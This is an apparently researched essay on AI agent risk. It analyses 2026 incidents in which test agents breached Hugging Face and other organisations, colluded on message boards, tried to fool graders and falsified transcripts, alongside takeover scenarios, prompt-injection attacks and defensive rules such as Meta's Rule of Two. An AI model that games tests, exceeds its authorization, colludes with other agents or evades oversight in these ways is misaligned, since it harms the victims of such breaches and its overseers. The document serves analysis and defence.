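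Events have supported the commercial half of the argument, since AI companies now compete to sell agents. The half about thinking is also right, but it doesn't show that a program needs access to other people's machines, because it can choose its own calculations on a sealed computer. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a system that only predicts can still help design good experiments, which scientists then decide whether to run. Waiting for approval would slow the work somewhat. A day's delay would matter a lot to a trading firm, but hardly at all in a laboratory where each experiment takes a month.

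### Many ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people if there were enough copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he notes that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates, he calculates that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

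The estimate depends on how much computing each copy needs. If a copy needs ten times as much computing time to match a person, there will be tens of millions of copies instead, which is still far more than the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the copies by switching off the servers, because the copies could persuade or pay human allies to rent property for them, or pretend to work normally while using a company's machines for their own plans. He also doubts that early warning signs would be enough, because revolutions often have them and still catch governments by surprise.

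Uther asked people who expect a great deal from large numbers of minds whether a laboratory with fifty researchers has more than human intelligence. If it does, he asked, why have laboratories not already designed better and better laboratories, with progress accelerating out of control? One answer is that raising and training fifty more researchers takes decades, whereas copying a program takes minutes. But organising several hundred million copies could itself be a serious problem.

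Karnofsky assumes that the copies share a goal hostile to people and coordinate to pursue it, and asks only whether they could win. His argument is a good reason to think that a catastrophe would not require *superhuman* intelligence, but it isn't evidence that intelligence alone would cause one, because his copies also act without permission and compete with people for control.

### One factor among several

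Some kinds of damage don't require intelligence, such as a worm clogging thousands of machines, but harm that has to continue once people start fighting back does. Intelligence alone is not enough if nobody listens to the system. If people act on its answers, whether intelligence is enough depends on how well they can judge those answers. The most defensible view is that intelligence is one factor among several, and that the others determine how much harm it can do.

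The number of successes to expect from a system is roughly the number of attempts it can make multiplied by its chance of success on each. A crude program that makes ten million attempts with a one-in-a-million chance would succeed ten times on average. A brilliant one with a 50% chance would average one success if it got only two attempts, and would have none if it got no attempts. Greater ability mostly raises the chance of success, as it did for successive Claude models on the replication test, while access to other machines mostly raises the number of attempts.

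The two numbers are not independent, however. A sufficiently persuasive system may talk its keeper into giving it more attempts, and a system that can rewrite itself may use its attempts to become more capable. Confinement is therefore less reliable for systems that are much cleverer than their keepers, which are the systems people would most want to confine.

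## What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments several times and entered computer systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests. These incidents are better evidence about the four properties than any thought experiment about a confined oracle, though some are much better documented than others.

It also matters who set the goal, because an attack that a person ordered is deliberate misuse, which this threat model leaves out.

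### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working break-in. To prove success, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company switched off the usual safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

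Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a shared software server asking other agents to upload a file it could not get. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI replaced the server, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were exchanging messages again.

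Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

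Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. They could have submitted these answers and received a perfect score. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

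The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grading worked. One agent found a way in on the morning of 11 July, and within hours hundreds of others had stopped their own work to join it. They ran their own code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control over part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days later and connected it with the breach the next day.

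#### What the agents knew

The agents gathered their own information. Nobody told them to read the paper, look for login details on the web or search Hugging Face for old test records. They also acted without approval, and many knew it. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

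A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another asked on the message board whether it could e-mail the owner of a dataset, and a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

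The vetoed e-mail is a small example in favour of Demski's hope that AI systems would keep one another in check. However, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Most were copies of a single internal research model, so they were hardly independent. Their safeguards against one another could also be mere formalities. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none did.

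The agents competed with people for resources in a limited way. They used strangers' accounts and a computer rented by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and they took control of machines that Hugging Face needed for its business. As far as the investigators could see, the agents did not try to keep these resources for any purpose beyond the test. Nobody reported that an agent had set up a copy of its model elsewhere.

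#### Notes, tools and training

Self-modification is harder to judge. One agent with little of its computing allowance left passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger allowance. The second agent then organised the work of hundreds of others. The agents also altered the software that ran their commands, so a transcript could show a different command from the one the computer had run. About 7% of the transcripts contain such false entries, and all those the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

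These changes to notes and tools count as self-modification under a broad definition, but no agent changed its own model weights. The notes could outlast the agent that wrote them, but wiping the server would erase them.

OpenAI's training did change the weights, and it sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found the original and copied it. Training rewarded the result, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that led to the incident. The model that did most of the hacking had also trained while agents were using the earlier message board.

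That may be why erasing the messages in July did so little good. The agents lost their notes but kept whatever habits training had given them. Calling this self-modification would overstate it, because OpenAI ran the training and the agents did not set out to change themselves. But behaviour that nobody wanted had a lasting effect on the model, which the staff could not remove by clearing a server.

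#### Whose goal was it?

The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the grader or information about it | 97 |
| To find a solution or the records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
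| To see what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of this can be traced to the test OpenAI had assigned. Helping other agents is harder to explain this way, because some agents hurt their own chances by doing so. Agents with little of their allowance left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. Another agent still had a very large allowance, but after others urged it to give up its attempt, it reasoned that it might already have almost no chance of success and wrote "Sacrifice rational".

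Nobody had told these agents to help strangers cheat. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to the message board. This explanation is plausible, and a researcher at the company told the investigators something similar, but the investigators did not test it.

Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Copies of the same model accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators caught Sol making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details, although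 the investigators say they noted every important removal.

### A message board on an old wiki

Agents had used someone else's website as a message board before the July attack. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on a German wiki for software developers that had received only 20 edits in the previous ten years. The activity began on 24 May and largely stopped on 22 June, a day after people at OpenAI appear to have started looking at the pages.

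The agents had to answer series of questions by searching the web. They had plenty of time for the first question in a series but only about a minute for each of the others, so an agent that learned the later questions from another agent could prepare its answers in advance. OpenAI had meant the agents to read websites without writing to them, but the agents found a way to write and used it to swap answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. When a human moderator deleted the pages, the agents made backup copies. Some posed as the site's administrator, according to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki. And A Hack That Went Undetected*.

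The four researchers who found the posts inferred that they came from OpenAI's agents. The agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to several websites.

The agents' reasoning is still private, and the researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or only a test. This affects whether the incident counts as self-modification. Either way, the posts were shared notes that helped whichever agents read them. If the task was part of training, a reward for a copied answer could also have taught the model to look for such notes again.

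The agents' goal again came from their assigned task. Their task was to search the web, but they widened it by asking one another for answers and studying their own restrictions. They competed with people only by filling up a site its owners had made for something else and taking up a moderator's time.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, it found six affected runs among 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The six runs belonged to three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations without authorization. Anthropic writes that these models ran without the usual monitoring and misuse filters but had been through their normal safety training.

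Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were each involved in one of the three incidents, during exercises in which a model has to break into a practice target. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

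If the models did believe this, their actions were unmediated, because no person approved the break-ins, but not knowingly unilateral. Breaking into the wrong system by mistake is a different failure from knowing it is the wrong system and continuing. The difference may not matter to the victims, but it matters for prevention, because better obedience would not have stopped models that thought they were obeying.

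Research on whether models can recognise tests has mostly addressed the risk that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested. In these incidents, models instead behaved badly because they mistakenly thought they were being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber testing runs. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards.

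In Australia, an OpenAI agent got past controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that no patient records were found. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists this among incidents that happened during training or evaluation, along with access to a research organisation's private data and changes to another organisation's database. Changing a database could do more harm than reading it, because other people may rely on the altered entries.

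### Attacks from September to December

In the autumn, several reports described agents attacking companies from outside. These cases are less informative about this threat model because in most of them it is unclear who set the goal.

Spain's data protection agency began investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software.

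Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, disclosed a breach on 30 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* quotes the company as saying that an external actor used agents to get into its internal systems, so the goal came from the attacker rather than the agents. The attacker accessed customers' names and e-mail addresses, but the company had no evidence that passwords were taken.

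In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for login details to the company's cloud account. Related attacks obtained cloud login details at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). "Autonomous" could mean either that the agent chose its own target or that it carried out a criminal's instructions without further help.

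### The four properties, case by case

The table uses the broad definitions given so far, so "changed itself" includes changes to notes and tools. "Unclear" means the public accounts do not settle the question.

| Case | Who set the goal | Gathered its own information | Changed itself | Acted without approval | Competed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, through a test | Yes | Notes and tools only | Yes, often knowingly | Yes, for accounts and machines |
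| German wiki | OpenAI, through a research task | Yes | Shared notes, lasting effect unclear | Yes | Slightly, for a website |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic, through tests | Probably | Unclear | Yes, apparently by mistake | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, through tests | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Australian Medicare portal | Probably OpenAI, through a task | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
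| Spanish data breach | Unclear | Allegedly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's business systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chainalysis | An outside attacker | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The attacker did |
| Perplexity and two others | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The table shows that, wherever the record is good enough to judge, these agents gathered information and acted without a person in between. Broadly, they neither changed themselves in a lasting way nor had goals of their own. The Hugging Face breach complicates this second finding, because training made some of the bad behaviour last and some agents worked for a group that nobody had asked them to serve.

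The goals came from people, but that is also less reassuring than it sounds. Omohundro's chess robot gets its goal from its designers too, and the danger in his argument comes from what it does to achieve that goal. The agents that sought login details and infrastructure because these might be useful later behaved much as he predicted. They did so to get a test score, in an evaluation that would not have benefited them.

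### Are these agents "rogue"?

News reports often used the word "rogue". *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) refers to OpenAI's "rogue models". The programmer Simon Willison titled his post *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), but in the text he called the episode an accidental cyberattack.

Both descriptions can be right, because "rogue" has two meanings. A rogue trader breaks his bank's rules, often to produce the profits that the bank rewards, and the Hugging Face agents fit this meaning well. A rogue robot in a film turns against its makers and pursues its own plans, and there is little evidence of that in any of these cases. Anthropic's models fit neither meaning if they really thought they were attacking a practice target. "Unilateral" is a safer word because it describes the missing consent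 without implying a motive.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. NDTV reports that OpenAI also classed the wiki case as misalignment, rather than a security breach that needed urgent disclosure, and had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said that the agents had "crossed a line" and that their behaviour amounted to hacking.

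Olejnik has the stronger argument. An incident can be both misalignment and a breach, because misalignment is a possible cause of what the agents did and a breach is what happened to the people who ran the site. Someone whose website fills up with thousands of unwanted pages needs to know about it, whatever the cause.

### An early warning or a badly run test?

People who have studied the Hugging Face breach disagree about what kind of event it was, even when they agree on nearly every fact. One interpretation is that it was an early instance of the dangerous combination of autonomous information gathering, self-modification and unilateral action. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and warns that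 criminals will copy the approach.

The other, more mundane interpretation is that the persistent agents did the sort of thing that training had rewarded. OpenAI had given them impossible tasks, switched off their safeguards and let them share a server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An ordinary computer program would also cause trouble under such conditions, without having any ambitions.

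A good deal of evidence supports this second view. Posts about the unsolved tasks dominated the message board, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to join it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. If the breach had come from a deep drive for power, changing the software and instructions should not have made so much difference.

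That result comes from OpenAI itself, and it is less reassuring when many agents run at once. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would leave seven, and the attack needed only one agent to find the way in before hundreds followed. The comparison is rough because the new test measures individual models rather than groups, but a group may be more dangerous than its average member.

Carelessness also explains how the agents got out much better than why they went on, since having an opportunity doesn't make an agent take it. OpenAI's carelessness can't account for the breach of Hugging Face's own defences, or of server software whose flaws nobody had known about. It also doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. Someone could reply that training had rewarded cooperation, but the agents would then have been extending rewarded behaviour to situations that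 no reward had covered, which is close to what people who worry about misalignment have been describing all along.

The narrowness of the agents' interests counts against the early-warning interpretation. Their interest in Hugging Face faded partly because they found nothing useful about the grader. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents wrote that they would wait for the service to come back. The agents put a great deal of effort into fooling an automatic grader and very little into deceiving people, whereas an agent intent on keeping its power would have done the opposite.

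Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same article suggests that the models may not have thought of their behaviour as cheating. The transcripts released to the investigators a few days later contradict that suggestion, but not Carreira's remark.

The interpretations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes admit. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Training had inclined the agents to use the opportunity that poor security gave them. It is still disputed whether fixing the security and the tasks would be enough, or whether more capable and more persistent agents would find other opportunities. The summer's incidents cannot settle this because they took place before anyone had made those fixes.

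### Why there is no accident rate

The rates in these cases differ too widely to give a single probability. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. At OpenAI, 700 agents out of tens of thousands joined the attack, which could be anywhere from under 1% to a few percent. The UK institute's 10 runs out of 122 come to 8%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate.

These numbers measure different things. An unsanctioned action may be much less serious than breaking into a company. The OpenAI agents also influenced one another, so the breach could arguably count as 700 failures or as one. More importantly, none of the three figures comes from ordinary use. The agents in these tests had been told to hack something, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. The rate for an agent that books flights is presumably far lower, but there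 are far more such agents.

Public reports are too incomplete to fill the gap. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause and 12% named the exact model and version. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the list, and outsiders may find one by accident, as with the wiki.

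The cases also don't show what happens when all four properties are present in full. In the best-documented one, the agents' self-modification was mild and mostly temporary. Many of them stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and the attack lost its organisers. Agents that could save their experience in their own weights, or pass it to a successor, might have resumed where they left off. They might also have abandoned the attack, since their goal would have expired with the test.

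According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover that question. Answering it would require experiments that give the same agents more memory, more time or a different goal, in a far more secure enclosure than the one they escaped from in July.

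## Whether withholding one property removes the danger

If the four properties are dangerous mainly in combination, people do not have to give up all of them. A bakery chain could let its program search the web and learn from its own results, but make it wait for approval before it changes a price. In the earlier example with four checks, restoring any one check stops nine in ten harmful actions, and a perfect check would stop them all. The chain can therefore withhold whichever property it needs least.

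This inference applies only to harms that require every property, and the harm from a false flour price requires just one. It also assumes that the chain can withhold a property completely and keep it withheld.

### How a withheld property comes back

It is hard to withhold a property completely. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and trying to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

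Small gaps matter more when many agents look for them, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

A system may also recover one property by using another.

| Property withheld | How it could come back |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | The system gets another agent, or a person, to look something up |
| Changing itself | It leaves notes on a public website and reads them in its next session |
| Acting without approval | It buries the harmful step in a long script, and a tired reviewer approves it |
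| Competing with people | Its owner gives it a new task that needs somebody else's resources |

The second row is close to what happened on the German wiki, where agents stored notes on a site that OpenAI did not control. The last row differs from the others because competition is a situation, which an owner can't turn off like a permission. An owner can reduce it, for example with a fixed budget, but that won't stop customers from replacing their staff.

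The ability to act without approval is probably the easiest property to withhold reliably. Ordinary software outside the model can block a payment regardless of what the model has read or concluded, but nobody can filter what a model reads with the same certainty.

Several systems together can also have a combination of properties that none of them has alone. Suppose one agent reads a company's incoming mail but has no passwords, while a second has the passwords but never reads mail from strangers. If the first sends the second a summary every morning, the summary can carry a stranger's instruction to the agent with the passwords.

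*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests 14 attacks on groups of agents. The attacker controls some text that at least one agent processes, but doesn't control any of the agents. Attacks that passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time. In one of them, an agent writes replies so long that they push the next agent's instructions out of the text it is working from. Attacks through the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, succeeded slightly less often, at 28%, but did the most damage per success because they turned one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system. An owner who withholds a property therefore has to withhold it from the group as a whole.

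### Two rules from computer security

Security engineers have used the same inference for years. As Willison noted in *Chromium Docs* (2025), the project behind Google's Chrome browser added a "Rule of 2" to its documentation in 2019. Under this rule, code may have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. For example, code that reads files from strangers may be written in an unsafe language if it runs with few permissions.

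Two rules from 2025 apply this thinking to AI agents. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines three features. In October, Meta published a broader version, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Exposure to untrusted content | A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
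| What it can reach | Access to private data | B: it can access sensitive systems or private data |
| What goes out | The ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal data | C: it can change state or communicate externally |

Changing state means making a lasting change, such as deleting a file. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of the three properties within one session. An agent that needs all three in one session must not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

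#### An e-mail assistant

Meta works through the case of an assistant that reads a user's inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. A spam message tells the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the assistant reads strangers' mail (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send messages (C). Taking away any one of these breaks the chain:

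- Without A, the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model.
- Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real inbox, so it has nothing worth stealing.
- Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

The three versions differ in usefulness. A shop can't ignore mail from strangers, because most of its customers are strangers. An assistant with no inbox is useful for little besides training. Most owners would choose the third version, though it takes them some time for each message.

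The alternative is to keep all three properties and filter out hostile mail. Suppose an attacker's message works 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the public competition described earlier. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. A filter that catches 95% of the messages lowers that chance to 22%, but it rises to 92% if the attacker sends 10,000 messages. Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security for this reason. An assistant that cannot send mail to the attacker will not forward the inbox, however many times the attacker tries.

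#### Criticism of the rules

Willison found gaps in both his own rule and Meta's. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft, though a hijacked agent can do worse things, such as deleting data. He liked that Meta's rule also covered changes of state. But Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", and he pointed out that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state can do harm without any private data.

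Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can write to and communicate with any system except those that matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's definition, but B becomes very broad. Someone has to decide in advance which systems matter, and a system that looks unimportant may hold a password to an important one.

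The rule applies only "within a session", which leaves another gap when an agent can modify itself. Suppose the assistant reads a spam message in the morning and saves a note that invoices should go to a new address. In the afternoon, it starts a fresh session with no access to strangers' mail, reads its own note and sends the invoices. Each session satisfies the rule unless the owner also treats the agent's notes as untrustworthy input. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, for example by browsing the web and then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems. It warns that such a switch is safe only if it breaks the whole chain of steps an attacker needs.

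Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta adds that the rule will not suit some of the most popular uses, such as background processes where nobody is available to approve actions.

Detection methods do not yet seem reliable enough to make the rule unnecessary. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to each defence, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. People in an online competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund got past all of them.

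*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) suggests a deeper reason. The study tested two of Meta's detectors on 8,400 businesslike e-mails in two versions that differed by one clause, with only one version claiming authority for a request. The detectors scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing gives 0.5. The test was harsh because the detectors are built to detect stock phrases such as "ignore all instructions", and these e-mails contained none. But no detector can tell from the wording alone whether a sentence such as "the director has approved this payment" is true or fraudulent.

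These rules are a precedent for the reasoning behind the four-part claim, but they do not test it. Untrustworthy input overlaps with information gathering, and outside communication overlaps with unmediated action, but neither rule mentions self-modification or competition. Both rules also assume a human attacker. An agent that decides by itself to look for passwords does not need a hostile e-mail to prompt it, so withholding untrustworthy input would not stop it.

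### Red lines and lists for advanced AI

Proposals for more advanced systems mostly prohibit properties one by one. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid AI systems from:

- copying or improving themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance", which includes building new systems of similar or greater ability
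- taking actions that unduly increase their own power and influence
- substantially helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

The first red line limits self-modification, the second limits competition and the fourth limits unilateral action, but none limits information gathering. The scientists wanted governments to register powerful models and make market access depend on compliance. A later statement from Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, said developers should have to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Chinese officials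 who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic.

The wording is hard to apply. The line on copying concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a developer could cross it without the system copying itself. On a literal reading, the Qwen model that spread across four machines has already crossed it, because people approved the run but did not help with the copying. One could object that the researchers helped by preparing machines that were easy to break into. "Unduly" is even less precise, and a court might need years to decide whether it applies to an agent that doubles its computing budget.

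In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the call did not specify the lines, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Leaving the lines open made the call easier to sign, but left governments with the difficult task of deciding what they should be.

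Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, comes closer to the combined claim. In Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023), he said that an AI designed to rewrite its own code takes "a human out of the loop". He later said, according to Windows Central, that a system that improves itself, sets its own goals, acts autonomously and acquires its own resources would require "military-grade intervention". In December 2025, he left out acquiring resources and said that a system with the other three properties looked uncontrollable, according to Shehadi (2025), in *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*.

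His list overlaps with the four properties but replaces information gathering with goal setting. The July breach suggests that this threshold for danger is too high, since the agents attacked a company while pursuing a goal OpenAI had given them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested a lower threshold when he told ABC News in December 2024 that people should seriously consider unplugging a system once it can improve itself.

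In 2023, Suleyman also proposed a test in which an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. It would study the market online, negotiate with a manufacturer and sell the product, ideally with little human help. This is a good test of an AI system's power, and many companies would like to sell a system that could pass it. Passing it requires every property in the combination except self-modification.

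#### Company thresholds

The leading AI companies' frameworks instead let a model become more capable but require stronger safeguards once it passes a threshold.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework kept thresholds for self-improvement, the highest of which covers fully automated AI research, but moved self-replication to a list of topics for further study. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its own framework added manipulation as a risk and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's rules once set a threshold at models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company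 would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A company can withhold a property from the AI systems it offers customers and still grant it to those it uses internally. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that agents used internally could plant malware in the company's development systems, and that if AI speeds up research, governments may recognise new dangers too late to act.

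These frameworks limit self-modification more than any other property, but only when it amounts to automated research. An agent that rewrites its own notes every evening crosses none of their thresholds. The frameworks are also voluntary, so a company can change its own when compliance becomes expensive.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think intelligence is not the main danger, but they are much more confident that people can deal with the risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity or the internet and argue that it will change the world, but over decades and under human control.

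Their argument about speed distinguishes between new AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model has to retrain staff, settle who is liable and collect evidence that the model works on its own patients.

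They then focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. Tools and institutions have made people vastly more powerful over thousands of years, though human brains have changed little. People already use AI as one of those tools. An extremely capable system could therefore have little power if nobody connects it to anything important. The practical task is to keep AI systems from acquiring too much power, which does not require understanding or outwitting a superintelligence.

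Narayanan and Kapoor rely on methods that engineers already use to control AI systems. Auditors test a system before release, monitors watch it in use, and circuit breakers stop it when something goes wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. A payroll program, for example, can read salaries but can't send e-mail to strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

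Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stories about a machine that takes over the world to make paperclips leave out the people who would have to give it that power. They expect a company to want to see a system do well at less critical work before putting it in charge of anything critical. They also expect markets and regulators to punish carelessness in many industries, as happened to some makers of self-driving cars. They would rather make society resilient, for example by better securing the systems an attacker would target, than keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a society that relies on that restriction is in trouble if somebody else builds such a system.

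This account of how withholding should work is persuasive, and least privilege is a more general form of the security rules. The July breach is a problem for it, because OpenAI's test was supposed to be the less critical setting in which a model proves itself, and the agents reached a real company from there. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had not followed ordinary practice, since it let the agents share a server and did not act on an alarm, but OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI developers in the world and still failed to follow it.

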